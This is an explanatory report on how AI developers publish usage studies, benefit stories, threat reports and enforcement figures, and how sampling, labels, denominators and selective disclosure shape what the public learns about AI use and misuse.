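# Selective disclosure in AI developers' reports on how their models are used

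## What AI developers publish about the use of their models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and run them as online services (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), so they hold records of what hundreds of millions of people ask for and receive. Outsiders cannot see those records. Surveys can establish how many people use AI and roughly what for, but the public depends on what developers choose to release for more detailed information and for most of what is known about misuse.

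AI developers publish four main kinds of information about how their models are used. A usage study is a statistical report on what people do with a model, based on a sample of real conversations. A benefit report is a customer story, a time-saving estimate or a field study meant to show what a model is good for. A threat report describes selected cases in which the developer found and stopped malicious use. Enforcement figures are counts of banned accounts, appeals, reports of child abuse material and government requests for user data. European law requires some of the enforcement figures, but most of the rest is voluntary.

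### The four kinds of report

Economists write the usage studies. OpenAI's come from its Economic Research team and outside academics. One of the academics, David Deming, a labour economist and dean of Harvard College, helped write the 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* and says that no AI company has ever paid him. OpenAI now updates the paper's analyses every month on a public site called Signals. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes aggregate data that anyone may download and reuse. Anthropic publishes an economic index, a recurring usage study that maps conversations to jobs, tasks and places. It began in February 2025, and editions came out in January, March and June 2026. Google joined in July 2026 with *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April by occupation,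 household activity, country and language.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all write for policymakers and researchers. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) said it aimed to understand the economic effects early enough for both groups to prepare. Usage studies report what share of the sampled conversations concerned a given subject. Deming, for instance, puts practical guidance, information seeking and writing together at about 75% of ChatGPT messages, and coding at under 5%. Automatic classifiers, usually language models themselves, assign the subjects. These shares don't measure whether the help was any good, and Iscenko and colleagues point out that a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user reached their goal or saved any time. OpenAI reports shares of messages, Anthropic mostly shares of conversations, and Google shares of interactions. One long conversation can hold dozens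 of messages, so the companies' percentages are not directly comparable.

AI developers publish reports on the benefits of their products on no fixed schedule. Digital Watch's *Workplace study highlights Gemini's impact on creativity* describes a Google survey of more than 1,200 leaders and employees in six countries about Gemini in its office software, in which workers reported saving time every week. According to OpenAI's *Research and analysis* page, the company's Economic Research team publishes briefings on productivity in firms alongside its usage studies, for policymakers, organisations and the public. Prospective customers can learn from such reports what some users gained, or believe they gained, but a survey of existing users cannot show how they would have fared without the product.

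Usage studies can also include claims about benefits. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that time saved at home could be worth about $100 billion in the United States if it averaged 30 minutes a week. The 30 minutes is an assumption, because their data record what people asked Gemini about, not how much time they saved.

Security investigators write threat reports, which appear irregularly. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team published reports in March, August and November 2025, and its next, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September. OpenAI began its series in early 2024 and publishes under the company's name alone. It issued *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) in February, followed by its *June 2026 Threat Report* on influence accounts linked to China. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, covers a single network in Cambodia that OpenAI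 began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

These reports are intended for other developers, governments and civil society, who can learn from them how determined attackers have used a model and what resulted, but not how often this happens. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel it had found. A few publications combine different kinds of reporting. Anthropic has published statistics on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and the percentages describe only those accounts, not all Claude users.

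The companies publish figures on their enforcement actions every half-year on their transparency pages, for regulators and the general public. Anthropic, whose Safeguards Team runs the detection, lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 but does not give its total number of users alongside that figure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests and child-safety reports for the same months but not the number of banned accounts. Both companies also file reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. One of these, OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, covers a full calendar year.

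The number of reports a developer files about child sexual abuse material is not a reliable way to compare how much abuse different services attract. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, and Anthropic sent 15,079. But the two companies' services differ greatly in size, a company that looks harder will find more, and OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content.

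### Which developers publish which kinds

As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publish all four kinds, and Google comes close. Besides ATLAS and its workplace research, Google publishes threat reports, which OpenAI welcomed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It also publishes counts of child abuse reports, but TechStory notes that these often don't separate out the reports that involve AI.

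Microsoft publishes on adoption and on threats. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft report that 1.2 billion people took up AI in three years, a figure that counts users but does not show what they do with AI. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described a method of stealing data through hotel WiFi, and Anthropic later reported that a group using Claude had adopted the method. Microsoft's paper is therefore more a report on attackers, whatever tools they use, than an account of how people misuse Microsoft's own models.

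The evidence on Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers is indirect. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta's score had halved in a year, and Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 30. The scores also cover training data, computing power and much else, so a low score does not prove that a company publishes no reports on use. Still, usage and its effects were among the subjects on which the thirteen companies disclosed least. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attributes the gap between American and other companies to this area.

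xAI appears to publish the least of the large developers. The risk framework that xAI (2025) wrote to comply with a Californian law sets out how the company means to handle catastrophic risks, which is a different subject from what people do with its model Grok, and xAI does not seem to have issued a usage study, a threat report or a count of bans.

Publishing often does not guarantee a high score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36, although the index came out before ATLAS. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95.

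Some of the difference between developers may have a technical cause. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download, and developers receive no record of use when their models run on somebody else's computer. Developers that host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, according to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and campaigners. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek also run chat services, so the technical cause can't fully explain the difference. Partnership on AI's 2026 ratings also differ by subject. It rated the leading developers' progress as significant in sharing usage information but only moderate in reporting incidents and policy violations. It rated the rest of the field's progress in reporting incidents and violations as limited.

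### Prevalence, denominators and framing: an invented example

Suppose a small firm runs a chatbot. Last month 100,000 people had a million conversations with it, 800,000 through the firm's phone app and 200,000 through software that other companies have built on the same model. Twenty of those people used 2,000 of the conversations to prepare frauds, 400 in the app and 1,600 in the other companies' software.

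Prevalence is the share of all use, or of all users, that involves something. Here the prevalence of fraud is 0.2% by conversation (2,000 in a million) and 0.02% by user (20 in 100,000), a tenfold difference that comes entirely from the unit. The denominator is the total number of conversations or users, and without it readers can't tell whether a count such as 2,000 is large.

The firm then publishes two reports. Its economists use an inclusion rule (the rule for which users, products and conversations enter a study) that admits only the phone app and excludes the other companies' software. They report that 99.95% of conversations had nothing to do with fraud and that the most common subject was recipes. The firm's security staff describe two of the 20 fraudsters, who together emptied the savings accounts of sixty pensioners. Both reports are accurate, but readers of the first will think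 of the model as a cooking aid, while readers of the second will think of it as a tool for theft. Even someone who reads both will not learn that the overall rate of fraud is 0.2%, or that fraud is sixteen times as common in the other companies' software (0.8%) as in the app (0.05%).

The firm had those figures. Selective disclosure means publishing only some of what one knows, which can leave a false overall impression even when every statement is true and no one intends to deceive. The economists may have left out the other companies' software because contracts forbade them to look at it.

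Framing is the choice of unit, comparison and headline used to present a set of facts. If the firm had published the full count, it could have correctly announced either that 99.8% of conversations were free of fraud or that somebody used its chatbot to prepare a fraud every 22 minutes.

Other people can also change a study's denominator when they retell the study. Iscenko and colleagues found that people used AI for 21% of the tasks in the median occupation, counting only occupations with any AI use. Axios' *Google* (2026), a news report on ATLAS, described this as the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks. That is a different claim, because if ten accountants each use Gemini for a different task, ten of the occupation's tasks count as covered, though each accountant used it for only one.

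The table compares the four kinds of report in these terms.

| Kind of report | Unit counted | Denominator given? | How cases get in | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage study | Messages, conversations or interactions | Usually, as shares of the sample | Sampling from the products that the developer includes | Aggregate data at most; the conversations stay private |
| Benefit report | Survey answers, hours saved, customer stories | Sometimes, as the number of people surveyed | People who agree to answer, or customers whom the developer picks | Seldom |
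| Threat report | Operations, or networks of accounts | No | Investigators pick notable or novel cases | In part, where the developer shares technical traces or another company saw the same attack |
| Enforcement figures | Accounts, appeals, reports, requests | Rarely | All recorded actions of one type in the period | Bans, no; the bodies that receive reports or send requests have their own records |

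### Where developers and critics part

Developers defend each report separately. Each report addresses its own question, and the better ones list their limits. Anthropic warns that its threat cases are unusual, Iscenko and colleagues name the Google products missing from their data, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) states that it covers individual plans. On this view, an economic study of work doesn't need to cover fraud, and an investigation of a spy ring doesn't need to include percentages.

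Critics also consider what developers' publications, taken together, leave out. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a Partnership on AI review of thirteen developers that drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The review found that the public knows more than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but does not know how common harms or serious incidents are. It calls the record scattered and incomplete, which is a milder criticism than calling it misleading. Others distrust individual reports. After Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company says things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them unquestioningly. One post is little evidence against the report, but the complaint about verification has some basis because outsiders cannot inspect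 the conversations behind the report's cases.

The stronger charge is that a developer can be accurate in every report and still leave the public in the same position as the invented firm's readers, because the developer decides both what to measure and which results to release. Whether that charge holds depends a good deal on whether developers have the missing rates and withhold them, or nobody can yet produce them.

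## The developers' case for usage studies, and how the studies are made

How developers make their usage studies partly determines whether they are withholding the missing rates or don't have them. Each study covers only the conversations its researchers sampled and the questions they asked about them. If they sorted messages into writing, cooking and code, no one can calculate a fraud rate from the results.

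### Why developers publish the studies

Only the developers can see how the whole range of their users behaves. Outside researchers have some conversations to study, including two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but these come from particular settings. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduced the tool now called Anthropic Insights, contrasts them with the full range of use that the company can study on its own service.

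Outsiders can also ask people to donate their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study that shares its title with OpenAI's 2025 paper, did this in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It recruited people through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them a script that removed names and contact details before anything left their device. These histories show one person's use over several years, which is more than any developer publishes. But people who will hand over years of private conversations on a site like that are probably not typical users.

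Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on memory. Few people could say what share of last month's prompts concerned their job, or how often they wanted advice rather than a finished text. Job titles can also be a poor guide to how people use AI. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in the spring of 2026 and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage, managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Surveys can, however, cover what happens after the user closes the window, which a company's logs don't record. Anthropic ran its survey to learn how people thought AI was changing their work.

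OpenAI argues mainly that without published figures, "isolated anecdotes" could drive the debate while governments plan training programmes, schools rewrite courses and workers choose which skills to learn. It gave this warning when it launched its Signals site in February 2026. The concern is fair, because a story about a student who cheated with a chatbot may be true and still give no idea how many students do so. Google adds that AI seems to be everywhere but its effects are hard to find in official statistics on jobs, growth and productivity, so usage data may show a change earlier.

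The narrow scope of any single study is easy to defend. A national labour survey doesn't count embezzlement, for example, and nobody accuses the statisticians of hiding it. But a narrow scope is harder to defend across all of a developer's research, because the developer chooses which studies to commission.

### How Anthropic Insights groups conversations

Suppose a baker asks Claude to fix a formula in the spreadsheet where she tracks her flour orders, and Anthropic's sample includes her conversation. Claude extracts a few attributes from the conversation, such as the subject, the language and the number of turns, under instructions to leave out private details. The system then groups the conversation with others on similar subjects. Claude gives the group a title and a short summary, perhaps "fix spreadsheet formulas for small businesses", and places it under broader headings, so that an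 analyst can start from business operations and work down to spreadsheets.

Anthropic's analysts see the groups but not the baker's conversation. They can see a group only if it contains a minimum number of users or conversations, and Claude checks each summary again for anything that might identify a person. Anthropic admits that some private information could still get through, and it audits the system regularly. The minimum group size protects the baker's privacy, but it also hides rare uses, including harmful ones.

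This method's strength is that nobody has to guess the subjects in advance. In 2024 Anthropic ran it on a million conversations from the free and paid versions of Claude.ai, its consumer service. Building websites and phone apps made up more than 10% of the conversations, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Anthropic also found thousands of smaller groups, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and requests to count the r's in "strawberry".

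Anthropic's safety staff use the same tool to find misuse, which works at least where enough people are doing the same thing. In September 2024 they found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across accounts did. A few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations to the accounts behind it, but an economist at the company cannot.

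For the economic index, Anthropic also has Claude answer a fixed list of questions about every sampled conversation, and the answers become the study's statistics. Claude also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each job, such as "modifying software to correct errors." Anthropic can then use the task to link a conversation to an occupation, and the occupation to official figures on wages and employment.

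This last step matches a request to the job it resembles, which may not be the job of the person who made it. In November 2025 the second-largest group on Claude.ai was educational instruction and library work, at 15% of conversations, but Anthropic explains that these were mostly requests for help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. A teenager revising for a chemistry exam therefore adds to the figures for teachers. Similarly, the baker's spreadsheet might add to the figures for accountants or for some clerical job.

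### What the Economic Index found in 2026

For its January edition, Anthropic sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million records from its API, the interface through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. The data came from November 2025. Anthropic introduced five measures that it calls economic primitives:

- how complex the task is;
- how much skill the user's prompt and Claude's answer show, expressed as years of education;
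- whether the purpose is work, coursework or personal;
- how much Claude decides for itself;
- whether Claude succeeds.

Coding was the most common use, with computer and mathematical tasks making up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai and 46% of API records. Of the more than 3,000 tasks that appeared on Claude.ai, the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. Success rates fell as tasks grew longer.

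The best-known figures in the index show how conversations split between augmentation and automation. Claude first assigns each conversation to one of five patterns, two of which Anthropic counts as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and then sends corrections. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, asks for an explanation, or asks Claude to check the user's own work. In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation was far more common in the API, as one would expect when a company's program sends the requests and no person is there to reply.

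Anthropic also measures where people use Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use and Denmark's 2.1 means about twice the average. It does the same for American states, and in January it estimated how fast they were drawing level. Write the score of a state as *A*. Anthropic fitted the equation

ln *A*(now) = α + β × ln *A*(three months earlier)

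and found a β of about 0.77. Each quarter, in other words, a state kept 77% of its distance from the average, measured in logarithms. The time needed to halve that distance is ln 0.5 / ln β, or about 2.7 quarters. At a β of 0.99, which Anthropic takes as typical of important technologies in the twentieth century, it would be about 17 years. Anthropic concluded that the states might reach equal use in two to five years and warned that the estimate rested on a single change over three months. The warning was justified. By March the estimate was five to nine years.

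The March edition covered one week, 5 to 12 February 2026. Augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai, and automation fell sharply in the API. Anthropic also found that use on Claude.ai had become more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling to 19% of conversations. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%.

Some of these changes had more to do with holidays and a move between products than with new habits. Students in several countries were on holiday that week, and programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a coding tool whose use Anthropic counts as API traffic. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and each request gets its own label. A programmer who switches tools but does the same work can therefore change the figures for both Claude.ai and the API. This may help explain why automation fell in the API as more coding moved there.

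In June, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples, which can miss a good deal, with a small continuous sample that made it possible to follow use by the hour. Personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and recipe requests peaked at around 6 p.m. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

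Anthropic also added a classifier that sorts conversations by what they produce, using more than thirty categories. In chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). How people work with Claude depends strongly on the product. The median conversation that ended in a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Any overall figure for automation therefore depends on each product's share of the sample.

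The June edition also linked usage to the survey of users. People who handed over more of their tasks expected AI to do more of their work within a year, and were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may delegate more. Women made up only 12% of the linked respondents, so the result mainly describes men who use Claude often.

### OpenAI's series, from the 2025 paper to Signals

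OpenAI's series began in September 2025 with *How People Use ChatGPT*. The method has fewer steps than Anthropic's. OpenAI samples individual messages and removes identifying details. A language model then reads each message together with what came before it and labels it. One instruction is to judge whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work, with two examples: "rewrite this HR complaint" is work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is not. Another is to decide whether the user is asking for information or advice, wants ChatGPT to do something, or is merely expressing a thought. A third is to choose a topic.

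The team linked sensitive records to compare users by occupation and education, but no researcher read the messages or saw anyone's job history. The researchers sent queries to a secure environment that held employment records and received only totals for groups of at least 100 people.

By June 2025 more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. Practical guidance made up 29% of messages, and writing and information seeking about 24% each. Users were asking in 49% of messages, wanted something done in 40% and were expressing themselves in 11%. Personal use grew mainly because existing users changed their habits, and much less because of newcomers. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI stressed the economic value that people gained at work and at home, which such shares cannot measure.

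Signals, which continues the paper's analyses, began with 100,000 messages a month and now uses a million. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 data files that OpenAI released in October. The table gives the main changes he found.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
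|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

OpenAI used the original instructions throughout and recalculated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, so changes in their wording cannot explain these shifts. A category's share can fall even while its number of messages grows. During the period the 2025 paper covered, for example, work messages kept growing, but personal messages grew faster.

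Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the new series doesn't exactly match the paper. Non-work use was above 70% in June 2025 in the paper, and is 67.8% in September 2026 in the recalculated series. A reader who compared the two figures would conclude that the share of work use had grown since the summer of 2025, but within the new series that share has fallen by almost twenty points since July 2024.

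The sharp drop in technical help needs similar caution. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and the company states that it probably understates business and technical use. The data also leave out Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other long tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use inside OpenAI. Some of the programmers who no longer appear in Signals probably switched to Codex.

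The October release also sorts work messages into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) invites researchers to match these figures with other economic data, but they can't go back to the messages and apply their own labels.

OpenAI protects the messages with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts. This guarantees that including or leaving out any one message changes the probability of OpenAI publishing a given figure by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a very small allowance called δ. OpenAI set ε (epsilon) at 2 in its first release, which gives a factor of about 7.4, and has since tightened it to 1 for the latest months, which gives about 2.7. The amount of noise depends on how far one message could shift all the published tables together. In the first release, a message could enter 21 tables with a weight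 of at most 1.5 in each, so its largest combined effect was √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9.

Noise on this scale matters little for a worldwide share based on a million messages, but more for a single topic in a small American state. OpenAI also suppresses any cell that contains 100 or fewer messages, so a use that made up one message in 10,000 would not appear in the monthly worldwide figures even if OpenAI had a label for it.

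### Google's and Microsoft's studies

Google's ATLAS study combines the two approaches. It groups similar interactions and then maps the groups to occupations and tasks. Its 14.65 million interactions came from the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* says that these products have a combined audience of more than a billion people a month and that the study covers over 150 countries and 140 languages.

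ATLAS's main result is that people used AI at work in about 70% of occupations, but for only 21% of the tasks in the median occupation. Axios reported that those 70% of occupations account for 90% of American employment. According to Fox Business' *Google launches global study of millions of AI chats*, more than 86% of conversations took place outside work.

That leaves less than 14% for work, compared with 32% on ChatGPT in September and roughly 46% on Claude.ai in February, once personal use and coursework are set aside. The companies count different units and define work differently, but a gap this wide probably also reflects real differences between their users. People bring everyday questions to a search engine, and Claude has always attracted programmers.

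The figures on automation are even harder to compare. Google found that under 10% of Gemini interactions seemed aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work, while Anthropic put automation at 45% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic counts every task that a user hands over, such as translating a menu, whereas Google counts only one kind of work, as a share of a total that includes chats about recipes and holidays. If 14% of Gemini interactions concerned work and 9% automated it, nearly two-thirds of the work-related interactions would be automation, a higher share than Anthropic's.

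Google has since extended the method to pictures. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) examines what people ask Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to create or edit. Google's researchers could not look at the images, many of which show users' families. They used a system called Urania, which builds differential privacy into both the grouping and the questions that follow. The researchers describe its guarantees as mathematical rather than heuristic. By that standard Anthropic's protections are heuristic, since they rely on a minimum group size and on Claude's ability to recognise private details. Anthropic has tested these protections, though testing gives less assurance than a mathematical proof.

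Microsoft's best-known study, published in 2025, is older and much smaller. It analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from 2024. People most often wanted help with gathering information and with writing. The researchers labelled the user's goal separately from what the AI did, and in 40% of conversations the two had no work activity in common. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is operating office equipment and the AI is giving instructions. A study that recorded only one of these activities could link the conversation to an office clerk's job or to a trainer's, depending on which it recorded.

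### When the model grades its own work

Some of the figures in these studies are judgements by the developer's own model. In the economic index, a conversation counts as a success if Claude rates it as one. Claude also estimates how long a person would have needed to do the task alone, which is the starting point for any estimate of time saved. If Claude gives a confident wrong answer and the user thanks it and leaves, the transcript looks like a success, though the user may find the mistake later or never.

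The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one very long task rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. They define a very long task as one that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, but these times are also estimates, not measured by timing people as they did the tasks.

Anthropic has checked its measures against outside benchmarks and considers them directionally accurate, which supports comparisons more than absolute levels. In March, for instance, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users on the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of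 use. If Claude overestimates its success by the same amount for new and experienced users, the bias doesn't affect the difference between them.

It may not be equal, though. Experienced users might get better answers because they write clearer prompts, or their answers might only look better to Claude. People who had poor results may also have stopped using Claude, and Anthropic notes that its sample cannot include them. A trial would be much stronger evidence of a benefit than any number of self-graded conversations if it randomly assigned people to work with or without Claude and had independent experts grade the results.

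### Only the questions somebody wrote

Labels also limit what the studies can show. OpenAI's list has about two dozen detailed topics, grouped into seven broad ones. The detailed topics include translation, cooking and recipes, games and role play, and relationships and personal reflection, but no topic is for harmful use. A fraudster's request for a friendly letter to a pensioner will probably be counted under personal writing or communication, along with requests for harmless letters. Someone in despair and someone wondering whether to text a former boyfriend may both be counted under relationships and personal reflection.

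OpenAI hasn't necessarily hidden anything. It designed the labels to find out what people want from ChatGPT, and the fraudster does want a letter. But outsiders can't use the published figures to answer a question about fraud, and they can't add such a question to the study.

Anthropic's grouping method partly avoids this limit because it forms groups without a fixed list. Anthropic compared the groups with the classifiers that its safety staff already used and found broad agreement, with a correlation of 0.71. In some of the cases where they disagreed, the grouping method caught prohibited material that the classifiers had missed when a user asked Claude to translate it. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons who asked about combat.

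However, the five measures of the economic index work like OpenAI's labels, and none of them records whether a conversation was harmful. Anthropic could easily add a question about harm and use Claude to classify each of the million conversations, with some errors. Deciding what to count would be harder, because rewording a question slightly can change how a great many conversations are classified.

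### How rewording one question changes the result

Anthropic counts a feedback loop as automation because the user contributes little. In an example nearly identical to Anthropic's own, someone pastes an email into Claude and asks for an edit, then writes "make it more casual". One could equally argue that this is collaboration, because the user read the draft, disliked the tone and steered the revision.

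Suppose Anthropic had asked whether the user gave any direction after the first answer, instead of whether the user handed over the task. Every feedback loop would then count as augmentation, and only directive conversations would count as automation. Anthropic has published the directive share for three months. In November 2025, directive conversations made up 32% of the total and all automation made up 45%, which leaves 13% for feedback loops. Counting these as augmentation would raise its share from 52% to 65%.

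| Claude.ai conversations | Automation, as published | Augmentation, as published | Automation, reworded | Augmentation, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 70% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 57% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | 65% |

The published August figures here come from the changes that Anthropic reported in January, so rounding may have shifted them by a point. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few conversations fit neither category.

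Under Anthropic's wording, automation overtook augmentation in August 2025. Under the other wording, automation never came close to overtaking augmentation, which led by 18 points. Automation rose until August and then partly fell back under both wordings, so the trend is fairly robust. But the headline that users now mostly delegate their work to Claude depends on how one classifies people who ask for a more casual email.

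Even carefully defined labels are still hard to apply to untidy conversations. The independent study *How People Use ChatGPT* reports agreement scores for its labels on 47 cases from India. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labels for a conversation's purpose scored 0.90, while those for asking, doing and expressing scored 0.51. With so few cases the scores are rough, but the gap is plausible, because it is usually clear whether an email is for work and much less clear whether "could you look at this?" is a question or an order.

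OpenAI publishes the full text of its classifier instructions, so other researchers can test alternative wordings on public collections such as WildChat and see which of OpenAI's categories are sensitive to wording. OpenAI would have to run the same alternatives on its own messages and publish both sets of results to show how much the ChatGPT figures would change.

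## Reports built from chosen cases: misuse and benefit

Usage studies draw on a sample, so a dull request is as likely to be included as a strange one. Threat reports and benefit reports start with cases that someone at the company thought worth telling. Security investigators choose the cases for threat reports, and sales or marketing staff usually choose them for customer stories. Both kinds of report describe a few striking uses in detail, estimate how much the model contributed, and seldom give the total number of cases from which these were chosen.

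### How investigators build a threat case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short account of how its team works, lists six steps: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards, and share the findings.

Developers can find cases through classifiers, enforcement staff, or tips. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes nine influence operations, or covert attempts to sway public opinion. It found seven itself. For the other two, OpenAI passed on a lead about a Kenyan operator, and All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company, sent a tip about a radio station in the Central African Republic.

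In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators kept looking into the case because the work was meant for a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

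A developer sees an influence operation earlier than a social media company does, while the operators are still planning and writing. Once the material is online, the developer's own records no longer help, and Anthropic says it then relies on public sources, data from other platforms and press reports. OpenAI did a lot of this outside work on the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with a few promotional posts written with ChatGPT. The investigators then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

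Attribution is sometimes easy, as when users of three Iranian accounts repeatedly named their own institutions while talking to Claude. In other cases it depends on small clues. The Burke Institute's website, for example, called Germany's last coalition government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages, so an English or German writer would be unlikely to come up with the name.

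Anthropic states its confidence in some of its attributions. It has high confidence that one operation traces back to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It has low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself. It names no organisation for a user in China who drafted documents for a naval weapon.

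### Rating uplift and reach

Investigators then estimate uplift, which Anthropic defines as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Anthropic considers the speed, scale and depth of the operation. For example, a politically motivated attacker working alone got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic judges that even a year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

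The investigators have seen a lot of attacks and may well be right. But nobody watched the same attacker try the same targets without Claude, so the uplift is an expert's estimate. Anthropic's estimates aren't always high. It describes Claude's help to a researcher planning work on a dangerous strain of influenza as mostly clerical, partly because its classifiers had confined the researcher to older and weaker models. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and reached a test launch, which apparently failed.

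Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads, from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo introduced it in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and later joined OpenAI as an investigator. Category One covers material that stays in a single community on a single platform. Category Five, in Nimmo's original version, covers material that prominent people amplify, and Category Six covers operations that provoke a policy response or call for violence. The table gives Anthropic's findings on its nine cases.

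| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Whom it holds responsible | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Russian state-aligned organisation | 4 |
| About 70 invented news sites, aimed at six continents | Own investigation | French advertising agency, clients unknown | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Own detection | Turkish technology company | 2 |
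| Copy for Russian state media | Own detection | Individuals working for or with the outlets | Not rated |
| Plans and material for Iranian propaganda | Own investigation | Three state-aligned institutions | 3 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Own investigation | One person, with no proof that a party was involved | 3 |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Own investigation | People linked to an exiled opposition movement | 2 |
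| Batches of political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Local operator, identity unknown | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Own investigation | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |

An operation can publish a lot and reach few people. The network of invented news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and hardly anybody read most of them. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found that state media had the widest real audiences, and they had listeners before anyone there used Claude.

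The ratings are less exact than a six-point scale suggests. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, defines Category Two as activity on several platforms that doesn't spread into authentic communities. OpenAI's August report reserves Category Three for cases with some sign of a real audience. By these definitions, the Bangladeshi operation looks more like a Two than the Three Anthropic gave it. Anthropic based its rating on matching videos that had appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

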